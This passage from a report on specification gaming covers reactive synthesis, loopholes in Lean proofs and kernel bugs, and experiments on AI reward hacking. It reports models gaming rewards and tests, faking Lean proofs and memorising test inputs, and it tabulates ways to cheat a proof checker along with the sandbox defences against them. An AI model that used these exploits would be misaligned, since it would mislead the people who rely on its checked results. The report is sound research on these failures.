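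The designers also can't simply require both A and G to hold. The obstacle may stay still forever, and no robot can make it move, so the tool would report that the task is impossible. Adding another goal to G, such as "the robot must always eventually leave the lower left", doesn't help either. A robot that parks in the lower left makes A false, so the implication from A to G holds even though the robot fails the new goal.

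### Changing what counts as winning

Bloem and colleagues argue that the fault lies in what synthesis asks for. They list four aims for a desirable system:

- *Be Correct*: meet the guarantees whenever the environment meets the assumptions.
- *Don't be Lazy*: meet the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail.
- *Never Give Up*: if success is not certain against every environment, still try to succeed against some.
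- *Cooperate*: where possible, let the environment meet its assumptions, or help it to.

Standard synthesis achieves only the first. They illustrate the difference with scores for the four possible outcomes, in which only the order within each column matters:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Met | Not met | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
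| Not met | Met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Not met | Not met | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The parked robot gets the maximum score in the standard column. In the error-resilient column, it scores lower than a robot that reaches its goals, but most methods of this kind still wouldn't favor the intended strategy over parking, because they compare strategies by their worst case. In the maze, the worst case is an obstacle that never moves, and both strategies then score only 1. In the cooperative column, parking gets the lowest score of all, below that of a robot that fails at its own task but leaves the obstacle free to move.

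This last column is harder to turn into a method than to write down. A tool could design the robot and the obstacle together so that both succeed, but the robot would then be guaranteed to succeed only with that obstacle. Bloem and colleagues survey several compromises and find that each falls short of at least one aim.

Ehlers and colleagues found a workable version for GR(1). Their controllers are correct in the usual sense, and every state they can reach has some continuation in which the environment meets its assumptions. Because the controller is correct, it also meets its guarantees in that continuation. Such a robot may still corner the obstacle for a while but must eventually let it out. Majumdar and colleagues later introduced essentially the same condition as *non-conflictingness*, which requires that after any finite stretch of play, the environment can still meet its liveness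 assumptions. Their algorithm produced the intended strategy on the maze.

The extra requirement adds little computation, at least in theory. The standard algorithm for GR(1) finds the winning states with three nested loops, each of which grows or shrinks a set of states until nothing changes. Majumdar and colleagues use four. For a game with n states and d nested loops, the running time grows as n to the power ⌈d/2⌉ (d/2 rounded up), so three and four loops both give n². Ehlers and colleagues also report that cooperation does not raise the complexity of synthesis.

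Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert developed a similar method in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (2024). Their "kind" controllers do not prevent the environment from meeting any of its assumptions, even when they could. They also offer faster ways to detect specifications that have the problem.

### Why no formula about single runs will do

These repairs all needed new algorithms because, as Majumdar and colleagues explain, non-conflictingness can't be added to the specification as one more clause for the old tools to handle. A formula in linear temporal logic is true or false of a single run, which is the complete sequence of positions from the start onwards. A controller satisfies the formula if each of its runs does. Non-conflictingness depends on what *could* have happened at each point, which a single run doesn't show.

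Majumdar and colleagues demonstrate this with a small abstract graph, but the maze also works. Suppose the robot has gone to the lower left, and the obstacle moves to the upper left and stays there forever. One robot would have stayed parked whatever the obstacle did. Another would have moved out of the way once the obstacle reached the upper right. The obstacle never went there, so the two robots produce the same run. The second robot is non-conflicting, because the obstacle could have completed its rounds at any time. A formula that accepts the second robot must accept this run, so it can't reject the first robot on the basis of this run.

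The first robot has other runs, including some in which the obstacle visits the upper right. But for each of those runs, another well-behaved robot follows the same run and would have moved aside if the obstacle had done anything different. So any formula that accepts all the well-behaved robots also accepts the one that parks for good. A stricter formula could exclude the parked robot, but it would also exclude some well-behaved ones.

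A logic that can refer to alternative futures doesn't have this limitation. If the only assumption is that the environment keeps reaching some set of states, the requirement is AG EF, which means that from every state the controller can get into, some continuation reaches that set. The GR(1) algorithm cannot handle this condition, so Majumdar and colleagues built a new algorithm that includes it.

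### What the proof rules out

This is a stronger remedy than the fixes in earlier sections. When Qi and colleagues added tests to stop GenProg's bad repairs, each test excluded only the repairs that failed it. A non-conflicting controller comes with a proof that it never makes the liveness assumptions impossible to meet, whether by parking in the lower left, blocking the middle or doing anything else, including things the designers never thought of. If no such controller exists, the tool reports that instead of returning a bad one.

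But somebody first had to identify the fault and define it exactly. Slugs gave no warning about its strategy for the maze, because the strategy satisfied the specification. Majumdar and colleagues could see that it was wrong because they knew what the robot was for.

Even the right definition depends on the application. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) points out that engineers may want a controller to enforce an assumption violation, for instance after the environment has done something that could not happen where the system will operate. Designers also write deliberate exemptions. The forklift's main guarantee excuses it from delivering cargo if the emergency switch keeps coming on or low obstacles keep appearing. Stopping because a person has pressed the emergency switch is not gaming.

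A non-conflicting controller can also fail its designers in ways that the definition doesn't cover. It has to leave the environment *some* way to meet its assumptions, but not a quick or easy one. Suppose the robot parks in the lower left and leaves only after the obstacle has visited the upper right a thousand times. The obstacle can still complete its rounds, and if it keeps visiting both corners as assumed, the robot will eventually get to its goals. The requirement permits this, because "eventually" sets no deadline. (The algorithm of Ehlers and colleagues does avoid unnecessary loops on the way to a goal, but that is a feature of the algorithm, separate from the requirement to cooperate.)

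Non-conflictingness also doesn't deal with assumptions that fail for other reasons. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system built on the assumption A that fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, A is false, and the controller satisfies its specification whatever it does next. It could stop serving planes altogether. The controller would then neglect the aim *Don't be Lazy*, which requires different methods.

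The newest evidence comes from Conner and colleagues, whose software turns GR(1) specifications into supervisors that choose a robot's next action. A supervisor starts an action, such as planning a movement, waits for a success or failure result, and then retries, tries something else or stops. The researchers compared two ways of specifying how failed actions and retries should work, each with and without a memory that a result was still pending. The test problems included a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a simulated delivery robot and a quadcopter, which they also flew.

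One combination produced supervisors that satisfied their specifications but could enter a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal. Only one combination gave usable supervisors in all six comparisons with both encodings tested. It was the simpler one, which used the formulation from the researchers' earlier work without the extra memory.

Conner and colleagues check each finished strategy with a separate program rather than requiring their controllers to be non-conflicting. The program looks for deadlocks, breaches of the rules about starting actions and reporting results, and states from which the goal is out of reach. If it confirms such a defect, the software does not build the supervisor. The researchers prove that the program finds every such defect and raises no false alarms, provided it can explore the whole strategy. It would detect a strategy that traps a robot in a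 useless cycle, but it measures progress against the goal the designer entered, so it cannot detect a mistake in the goal itself.

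## Machine-checked proofs as a specification

A synthesis tool produces a controller and, as a by-product, a proof that the controller satisfies a formula. Mathematicians and programmers can also make the proof itself the task. They state a theorem, ask an AI system to prove it, and run a program that checks the answer. This kind of specification ought to be hard to game because a proof covers every case its theorem mentions, rather than a few inputs as GenProg's tests did. The checker's verdict also doesn't depend on how the system found the proof.

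Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. A user writes a statement, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", and then a proof, usually as a series of commands called *tactics*. Lean's *elaborator* runs the tactics to produce a complete proof in a much more basic language. The *kernel*, a small program, then checks every step of that proof. The elaborator is known to have bugs, but a bad proof that gets past it should still fail in the kernel. A user can leave a gap by writing *sorry* in place of a proof, and Lean records that the theorem depends on an extra assumption.

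In February 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a Lean certificate can still be worthless. The proof may add assumptions or rely on malicious code that runs while Lean processes it. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets someone prove it on a technicality.

### Proving what somebody wrote down

In November 2025, Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, proved by itself a Lean version of problem 124 from Thomas Bloom's online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem follows from a known result.

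In a forum thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom explains that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof appears not to address it. The easier one appeared in two obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have meant the harder version there too and miswritten it, although he also gives a reason to doubt this. He accepts that Aristotle correctly proved a problem Erdős had asked in at least one place. So any mistake was in Erdős's text, which the formal statement matched.

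In a larger test from Google DeepMind, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an agent on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then available in an open library. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, and experts on the team confirmed after each success that the statement captured the original conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which they consider four unambiguously resolved. In two of the others, the agent proved some parts or a variant, and the problem itself remains open.

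The first part of problem 741, the last of the seven, uses the word "density" without saying which kind. The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows without limit. Some sets have no natural density because the share never settles. For example, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 is about 11% at 999 and 56% at 1,999, and it keeps swinging between roughly those values. Such a set still has a lower density (1/9 here) and an upper density (5/9). The agent disproved the statement for natural density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density is still open. One English sentence therefore had two formal translations with opposite answers, and Lean accepted a proof for each.

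Tsoukalas and colleagues present this as a benefit, because the agent's first proofs exposed the ambiguity and the problem's wording has since been amended. Something similar happened with a question from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems, which asks whether two spaces of functions coincide. The agent settled it for real-valued functions, and Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search found a candidate counterexample for that version, and the agent proved that it worked. Nobody can ask Erdős what he meant, because he died in 1996.

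### Disproofs that cost a dollar

Translating a conjecture into formal language can also introduce errors. DeepMind's team used an AI system to translate 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. To catch mistranslations, the team required its agent to first prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. The agent then proved 44 conjectures that human reviewers found to be correctly translated and new.

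Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI later gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models without rechecking the translations. The best model settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per attempt. Adamczewski announced this in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) on a mailing list for people who study such sequences, and its members found errors within hours. One claimed disproof was false because the translation had confused two sequences. Another conjecture said that a quantity is defined for every *positive* n, but the Lean version included zero, and the model disproved that version by taking n = 0. A second AI system, which summarised the proofs, detected the discrepancy. The safeguard would not reliably catch this kind of error, because it tests how the translation defines a sequence, not what the conjecture claims about it.

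The two faulty disproofs cost about a dollar or less each. Adamczewski recommends being sceptical whenever a model settles a conjecture for under $5, and he suspects that most of the more expensive results use correct translations. *OEIS Open* (2026), the paper on his benchmark, adds that conjectures about whole numbers are relatively safe to translate because they seldom depend on long chains of definitions.

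Proofs that come easily deserve suspicion, because a mistake in a formal statement can make it easy to settle. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements contain a mistake, and that half of these mistakes make the statement easy. A weak prover that can settle 1% of the correct statements settles 9 or 10 of them and about 25 faulty ones, so most of its accepted proofs are for faulty statements. A prover that can settle 30% of the correct statements settles 285 of them, along with the same 25 faulty ones and perhaps a few more. The weak prover looks far more prone to gaming, although both were trying to prove exactly the statements they were given.

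The problem persists with newer provers. *h1* (2026), an October paper on one of them, lists eight proofs of targets from DeepMind's library of formal conjectures. Two of the proofs came only after someone corrected the formal statement.

### Sixty-three correct answers

An earlier DeepMind project, which did not use Lean, indicates how much of the difficulty a proof checker could remove. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave 700 open Erdős problems to Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers, which mathematicians graded, setting 12 aside as ambiguous.

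| Grade | Answers | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) didn't solve the intended problem, often because Aletheia read it in a way that made it trivial. Most often, Aletheia chose the wrong one of two valid meanings of a technical term because nobody had told it the website's conventions. In other cases, the website or Erdős had misstated the problem. In the subtlest of these, Problem 75, the website had accurately copied a nontrivial problem from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia solved it, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's own wording was flawed.

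*LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes a system that translates research papers into Lean, cites the 6.5% figure and claims that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. Feng and colleagues say that formal verification cannot help with flawed or misread statements. Joseph Myers, a participant in the forum thread *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), was roughly right about how far each claim holds. He argued that formalising the answers would help separate the 137 flawed ones from the 63 correct ones, but would do much less to show whether a correct answer had proved anything interesting. If Lean had removed all 137 and nothing else, the share of answers that solved the intended problem would have risen from 6.5% to 21%.

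Formalisation might have done somewhat better. A prover working from a Lean statement can't choose the wrong meaning of a term, because whoever wrote the statement has already chosen one. Someone who knew the website's conventions could therefore have prevented the most common mistake by writing the statement, though not Erdős's own mistakes. But Kevin Barreto, one of the project's mathematicians, wrote in the same thread that he had pushed for automatic formalisation and that the idea was turned down because of the effort needed to check the statements.

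### A near-perfect score in training

A correct statement still needs a checker that reports the kernel's verdict. In September 2025, Andreas Gittis reported that a model he was training to prove theorems in Lean had suddenly risen to 99.83% on miniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems. *Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025) explains that every proof exploited the same bug. In his example, one tactic shows that 2 is less than a certain number and another shows that this number is at most 2, which gives the contradiction 2 < 2. Because of the bug, the first tactic took the number to be 3 and the second took it to be 0.

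The kernel rejected the proof because of the mismatch. But the panel that lists what remains to be proved showed "No Goals", which allowed the model to cheat. The error appeared only beside the theorem's name. The theorem was stated correctly and the kernel worked, so the fault was in the training signal. Gittis could have removed the exploit by rewarding only proofs that the kernel accepted.

A related fault had already appeared in a published paper. In April 2025, some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2 were found to be false, according to a history of such exploits in the thread *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025). An old version of Lean sometimes inserted *sorry* without a warning when a command that searches for useful lemmas failed. Anyone who had used Lean to list a proof's assumptions would have seen the *sorry*.

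Not every proof that passes only a weak check is false. One Lean command settles a step by running compiled code, so accepting the proof means trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. *h1* screened another prover's accepted proofs for this command and discarded 35 of them across nine runs. Harmonic's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also used the command, and an expert who reviewed each use by hand found nothing wrong.

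Lean either passes or fails a proof, which gave Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent little guidance in its search, so a cheaper language model also ranked unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. On problems the agent failed to solve, the top-ranked attempts often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when the agent was told not to do this. Other attempts relied on lemmas that the agent had made up but described as known results. The language model ranked these attempts highly, but none could count as a solution because Lean does not accept a proof that still contains *sorry*.

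### False proofs that the kernel accepted

On 22 July 2026, Lean issued a release to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to cheat.

The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it. Kumar's proof contained no *sorry* and passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean proofs.

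According to the official account, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, two unrelated bugs caused this. The kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but omitted a different check, and the proof was built to exploit both gaps. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. Someone else had reported the nanoda bug a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen that report.

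The false proof that Kumar published shows that a correct statement and the recommended checks were not always enough. Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from people or systems that might cheat, but according to Lean's release notes of 28 July (2026), the bug could be exploited even with Comparator. Kumar published the proof deliberately, so this is not a case of an AI system gaming its specification unprompted.

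Independent checkers remain a good defence, since an invalid proof must pass all of them. Lean (2026) lists several and invites people to submit more. But they are not always as independent as they look. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel. Users should also keep every checker up to date, according to the account of the incident.

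Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz episode, mentions Isabelle, among many others. People can now find these bugs more easily. In September the security company Trail of Bits, testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6, found a flaw in how Lean cuts up strings of text. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of Fermat's theorem as checked. The flaw was outside the kernel, and a later release fixed it.

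### What Epoch's checks block

Adamczewski and Bloom designed *FrontierMath Erdős* assuming that a model might cheat. It consists of 68 formal conjectures, all open in August 2026, which a model must prove or disprove. The model works in one sealed container and Comparator runs in another. Their paper describes six kinds of cheating that this arrangement blocks.

| Attempt to cheat | Why it fails |
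|---|---|
| Alter the model's own copy of Lean, its library or the problem file | Only the text of the proof leaves the model's container |
| Hide code in the proof that runs during compilation and changes the verdict | Compilation happens in a sandbox, and the verdict is computed outside it |
| Prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | The statement must be identical to a trusted copy |
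| Redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition that the statement uses must match the trusted copy |
| Assume the result, openly or with *sorry* | Only Lean's three standard axioms are allowed |
| Avoid the kernel, for example by switching it off | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

These rules would have stopped the false DeepSeek proofs and the 99.83% score. Users must still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. The Collatz proof was an attack on the kernel. According to the Lean release notes summarising the summer's fixes, some of the bugs also affect proofs checked with Comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda.

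The table also rests on the assumption that the trusted copy of each statement is correct. DeepMind's library supplied 50 of the 68 statements. An automatic pipeline produced the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of those against the original problem. Where a problem was vague, he chose the question that seemed closest to its spirit, usually the hardest one. This is probably as good a safeguard as anyone could arrange for Erdős problems, but it relies on one expert's judgement, which no program can check.

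The problems were also hard. Of the first five models tested, GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the conjectures and the other four resolved none. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

### A bet on the next false proof

Specialists disagree about how long such checks will remain reliable. In September 2026, two of them bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result would deceive experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend some time examining and discussing it. The flaw, which may be in Lean or in the statement, must still take at least 48 hours to come to light.

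Both expect more bugs in Lean and expect models to exploit them. The one betting that it will happen argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on theorem proving, because Lean can check the answers automatically, and that such training keeps producing models that cheat. He also fears the side effects, since a model that has learned to get past both the kernel and its developers' monitoring could probably deceive many people about other things.

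His opponent, who writes software that manipulates Lean proofs, thinks exploits are hard to hide from people looking for them. Comparator exports a proof as a plain data file that can't run code, so experts can examine it safely and in many ways. For instance, if someone writes the faulty definition in the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, the elaborator rejects it immediately. He concedes that his analysis barely covers mistakes in the trusted statement.

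That omission matters because the statement has been the easier target so far. The Collatz proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, while the faulty OEIS disproofs needed only a mistranslation and about a dollar of computing. But the bet requires a significant result, and mathematicians closely examine the statements of famous conjectures. Elliot Glazer, a contributor to the thread on standards for Lean proofs, thinks that people have already scrutinised Lean's version of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly. An error would be more likely to survive in a less famous result with definitions written specially for it.

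### Proofs about programs

Programmers can state theorems about software in the same way, and proposals for guaranteed safe AI depend on this. AI systems now write both the programs and the proofs. *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten AI agents built and proved on their own. LeanEval, a benchmark from Lean's developers, includes software-verification tasks. As in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a task counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the proof.

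A proof may cover only part of a program. In February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' partly verified cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), a partisan account of a bitter quarrel, disputes this. Even if CE Labs is right, its customers run the whole library, including the parts with no proof.

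When the proof does cover the program, the guarantee depends on the theorem. GenProg's sorting program, which returned an empty list every time, would also have passed a proof check if the theorem required only that, for every list x, the output f(x) is in order. (This example and the next are illustrations, not reported cases.) The program f(x) = [] satisfies that theorem, and a prover could show this in one line. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much, because the program can return a list of zeros of that length.

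To fix this, the theorem must require that f(x) contains exactly the numbers in x, each as many times as before. A list of numbers has only one arrangement in ascending order, so only the correct output now satisfies the theorem. Tests could never rule out every wrong output. The theorem still doesn't limit how long the program takes. A program that tries every order until it finds the right one satisfies it, although a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

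Compression is harder to pin down. The natural theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every file x.

A compression program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this specification and saves no space. The programmer can't add a requirement that the compressed file always be shorter, because no program could comply. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version, and decompression couldn't recover both. People want a program that shrinks the files they actually use. To specify that, the programmer needs a description of typical files or a sample to measure, and both are proxies for the files people use.

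A system that chooses its own theorem could prove the weaker version in each of these examples. It could also add a condition that no input meets, which makes the theorem vacuously true. Comparator prevents both by requiring a trusted statement, but only if someone other than the prover has written a good one.

If the checker is sound, a proof guarantees that the program satisfies the statement, or that the statement follows mathematically. The statement may still fail to capture the intent, but to check this a person has to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, however long the proof is. That may be two lines for a sorting program, but it can be far more for research mathematics. After Adamczewski's announcement, M. F. Hasler, a member of the mailing list, pointed out that Lean's mathematical library runs to well over a million lines, and asked how likely it was that a slight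 variation in some complicated definition had left a loophole that almost nobody would detect.

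## Whether the form of the specification or the strength of the search matters more

A loophole in a specification does harm only when a search finds it, so the documented cases of gaming could be due mainly to the strength of the search or mainly to the form of the specification. If search is the main cause, a system that searches less hard should game less, whether its task is a reward, a goal or a theorem. If form is the main cause, changing the form should reduce gaming even when the system searches just as hard. Both explanations could be partly true, but they call for different remedies.

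### A car that stops on the slip road

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early test of the first explanation. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments. They kept each reward fixed and made the learner more capable, for example with a larger network, longer training or finer control over its actions. The more capable learners often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one.

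In one environment, the learner controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 cars and all of them drive at 15 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops on the slip road instead, the other 19 can drive at 18, which raises the average to 17.1 even though one car never arrives. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, while smaller ones merged.

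The change was abrupt, and Pan and colleagues found several such thresholds. A designer who tests a specification on a weak learner and sees no gaming therefore learns little about how a stronger one will behave. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold for language models in a coding environment, where gaming became visible only in models that also showed, when probed directly, some understanding of how the evaluator could be exploited.

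### Larger models that game less

Other recent experiments suggest the opposite. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A crude reward scored only the structure of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A better one also scored the answer on keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged how many of the answers gamed the reward.

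| Model size (parameters) | Gaming, crude reward | Gaming, better reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models gamed less under both rewards, but the 4-billion-parameter model with the better reward gamed slightly less than a model eight times its size with the crude one.

Model size is a poor measure of search strength, which may explain the conflict with Pan and colleagues. A larger model can probably do more of the task as intended, so it gains less from a shortcut. Training longer on the same reward increases search more directly, and it made the gaming worse. In the smallest model, the crude reward kept rising while answer quality fell below its starting level.

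Yao and colleagues also compared three training algorithms under an extreme reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the algorithm that took longest to reach a high reward gamed about half the time and the two faster ones about two-thirds, so more effective optimisation produced more gaming when the reward and model were held fixed. However, one of the faster algorithms gamed less as model size increased and had the lowest rate of the three at 8 billion parameters, so the ranking differs between models.

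Capability and search also had different effects in programming tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and for two of the three agents it grew in later rounds.

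Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong, because a program can genuinely implement each feature and still have a bug in how two of them interact. Some of the gaming was unmistakable, though. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

### Harder tasks, longer reasoning and pressure

Two models with about the same ability can also differ greatly in how often they game the specification, so capability alone cannot account for the rate of gaming. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 87.9%, but Claude used no exploits while o3 used one in 11.8% of runs.

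The length of the honest solution also matters. In the harder versions of Thaman's tasks, the typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose in all 13 models, to 19.6% for o3 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The earlier argument about shortest plans predicts this increase.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in games. They hid the solution in a file and planted a bug in the game's code, then made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of the five models exploited these openings more as the games got harder. In longer sessions, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

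This complicates reports that newer models cheat less. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models tended to cheat less as they became better at a fixed set of programming problems, but acknowledges that the cheating may only have moved to harder problems.

Reasoning for longer is another way to search harder. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models from 2025 at low and high reasoning settings on eight kinds of task. All six gamed more at the high setting, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning. The setting may also have little effect on how long a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that it hardly changed how much two models wrote on arithmetic problems, and describes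 it as an upper limit that a model need not reach.

Training had a clearer effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and one from after. The trained model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was about 300% on coding tasks, which were common in the training, and 43% on the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the models without this training sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat.

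Telling a model that much depends on success has had inconsistent effects. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested five models on 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the description. The study preregistered the prediction that pressure would increase cheating. Cheating rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two Claude models never cheated. In an exploratory analysis of the other three, a history of criticised failures raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. In the games of Roth and colleagues, pressure made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less when told that their existence depended on winning.

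Comparisons between models vary size, training and choice of task all at once, so *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer any general effect of scale from them. Experiments that change one thing at a time support the narrower claim that optimising harder against a fixed, faulty specification tends to increase gaming, while being better at the task tends to reduce the need for it.

### A score that is good enough

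If search is part of the problem, designers can limit it. The simplest limit is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting any option that reaches a set threshold. Once a score reaches the threshold, the system gains nothing by raising it further.

But "good enough" sets a minimum score and no maximum. Suppose the threshold is 80, a legitimate plan scores 85 and a plan that tampers with the score gets 10,000. Both are acceptable, so a satisficer could choose either. A satisficer that examines plans from the shortest upwards would still return a loophole from the earlier set of 1,000, so any safety comes from the order of the search. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that building a machine that maximises the score would also meet the threshold.

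Satisficing gives up every improvement above the threshold, so designers have a motive to set it high. If they set it higher than honest work can reach, a system can meet it only by gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built such a case, in which a model had to record sales on the last day of the quarter and the valid sales fell short of its quota. It could reach the quota by logging someone else's sale or an invalid discount. This was one of the three settings with the most gaming on average.

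### Sampling from the best ordinary plans

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes a limit on the search that comes with a guarantee. The designer starts from a *base distribution* of ordinary actions, such as a record of what people do. The system ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one from that fraction at random, weighted by how common each action was in the base distribution.

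Let P(B) be the chance that the base distribution produces an action of some bad type B. The chance that the quantiliser produces one is

P(B and in the top share) / q ≤ P(B) / q,

because an action that is both bad and in the top share can't be more common than a bad action. If a type of action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the system samples from the top 1%, the bound is 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. This holds even if every action of that type gets a perfect score.

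The derivation does not depend on what the score measures or how the designer wrote it, so the same bound applies to a reward, the number of tests passed or the estimated probability of satisfying a formula. This is the clearest example of a limit on search that helps with every form of specification.

The next table shows what the limit costs when the scores in the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

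| Sample from | Average score | Highest possible chance of a 1-in-10,000 action |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50 | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 95 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 1% |
| Top 0.01% | 99.995 | 100% |

Here the restraint reduces performance only slightly, since sampling from the top 10% already gives most of the benefit. It reduces performance a lot when the best behaviour is rare, because the bound applies to good actions as well as bad ones. AlphaGo's developers reported that the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its famous move against Lee Sedol. A quantiliser sampling from the top 1% of human play would have chosen that move at most 1% of the time.

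The base distribution must also already be fairly safe. About 1.2% of the demonstrations in *Countdown-Code* were cheats, so sampling from the top 10% of them could produce a cheat up to 12% of the time, and sampling from the top 1% could produce one every time. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee too. A system that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of a bad action, has about a 63% chance of taking at least one.

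### Keeping close to a known policy

A related method lets the system learn freely but penalises it for moving away from a *reference policy* whose behaviour is acceptable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) developed a version in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ completely. Gaming occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

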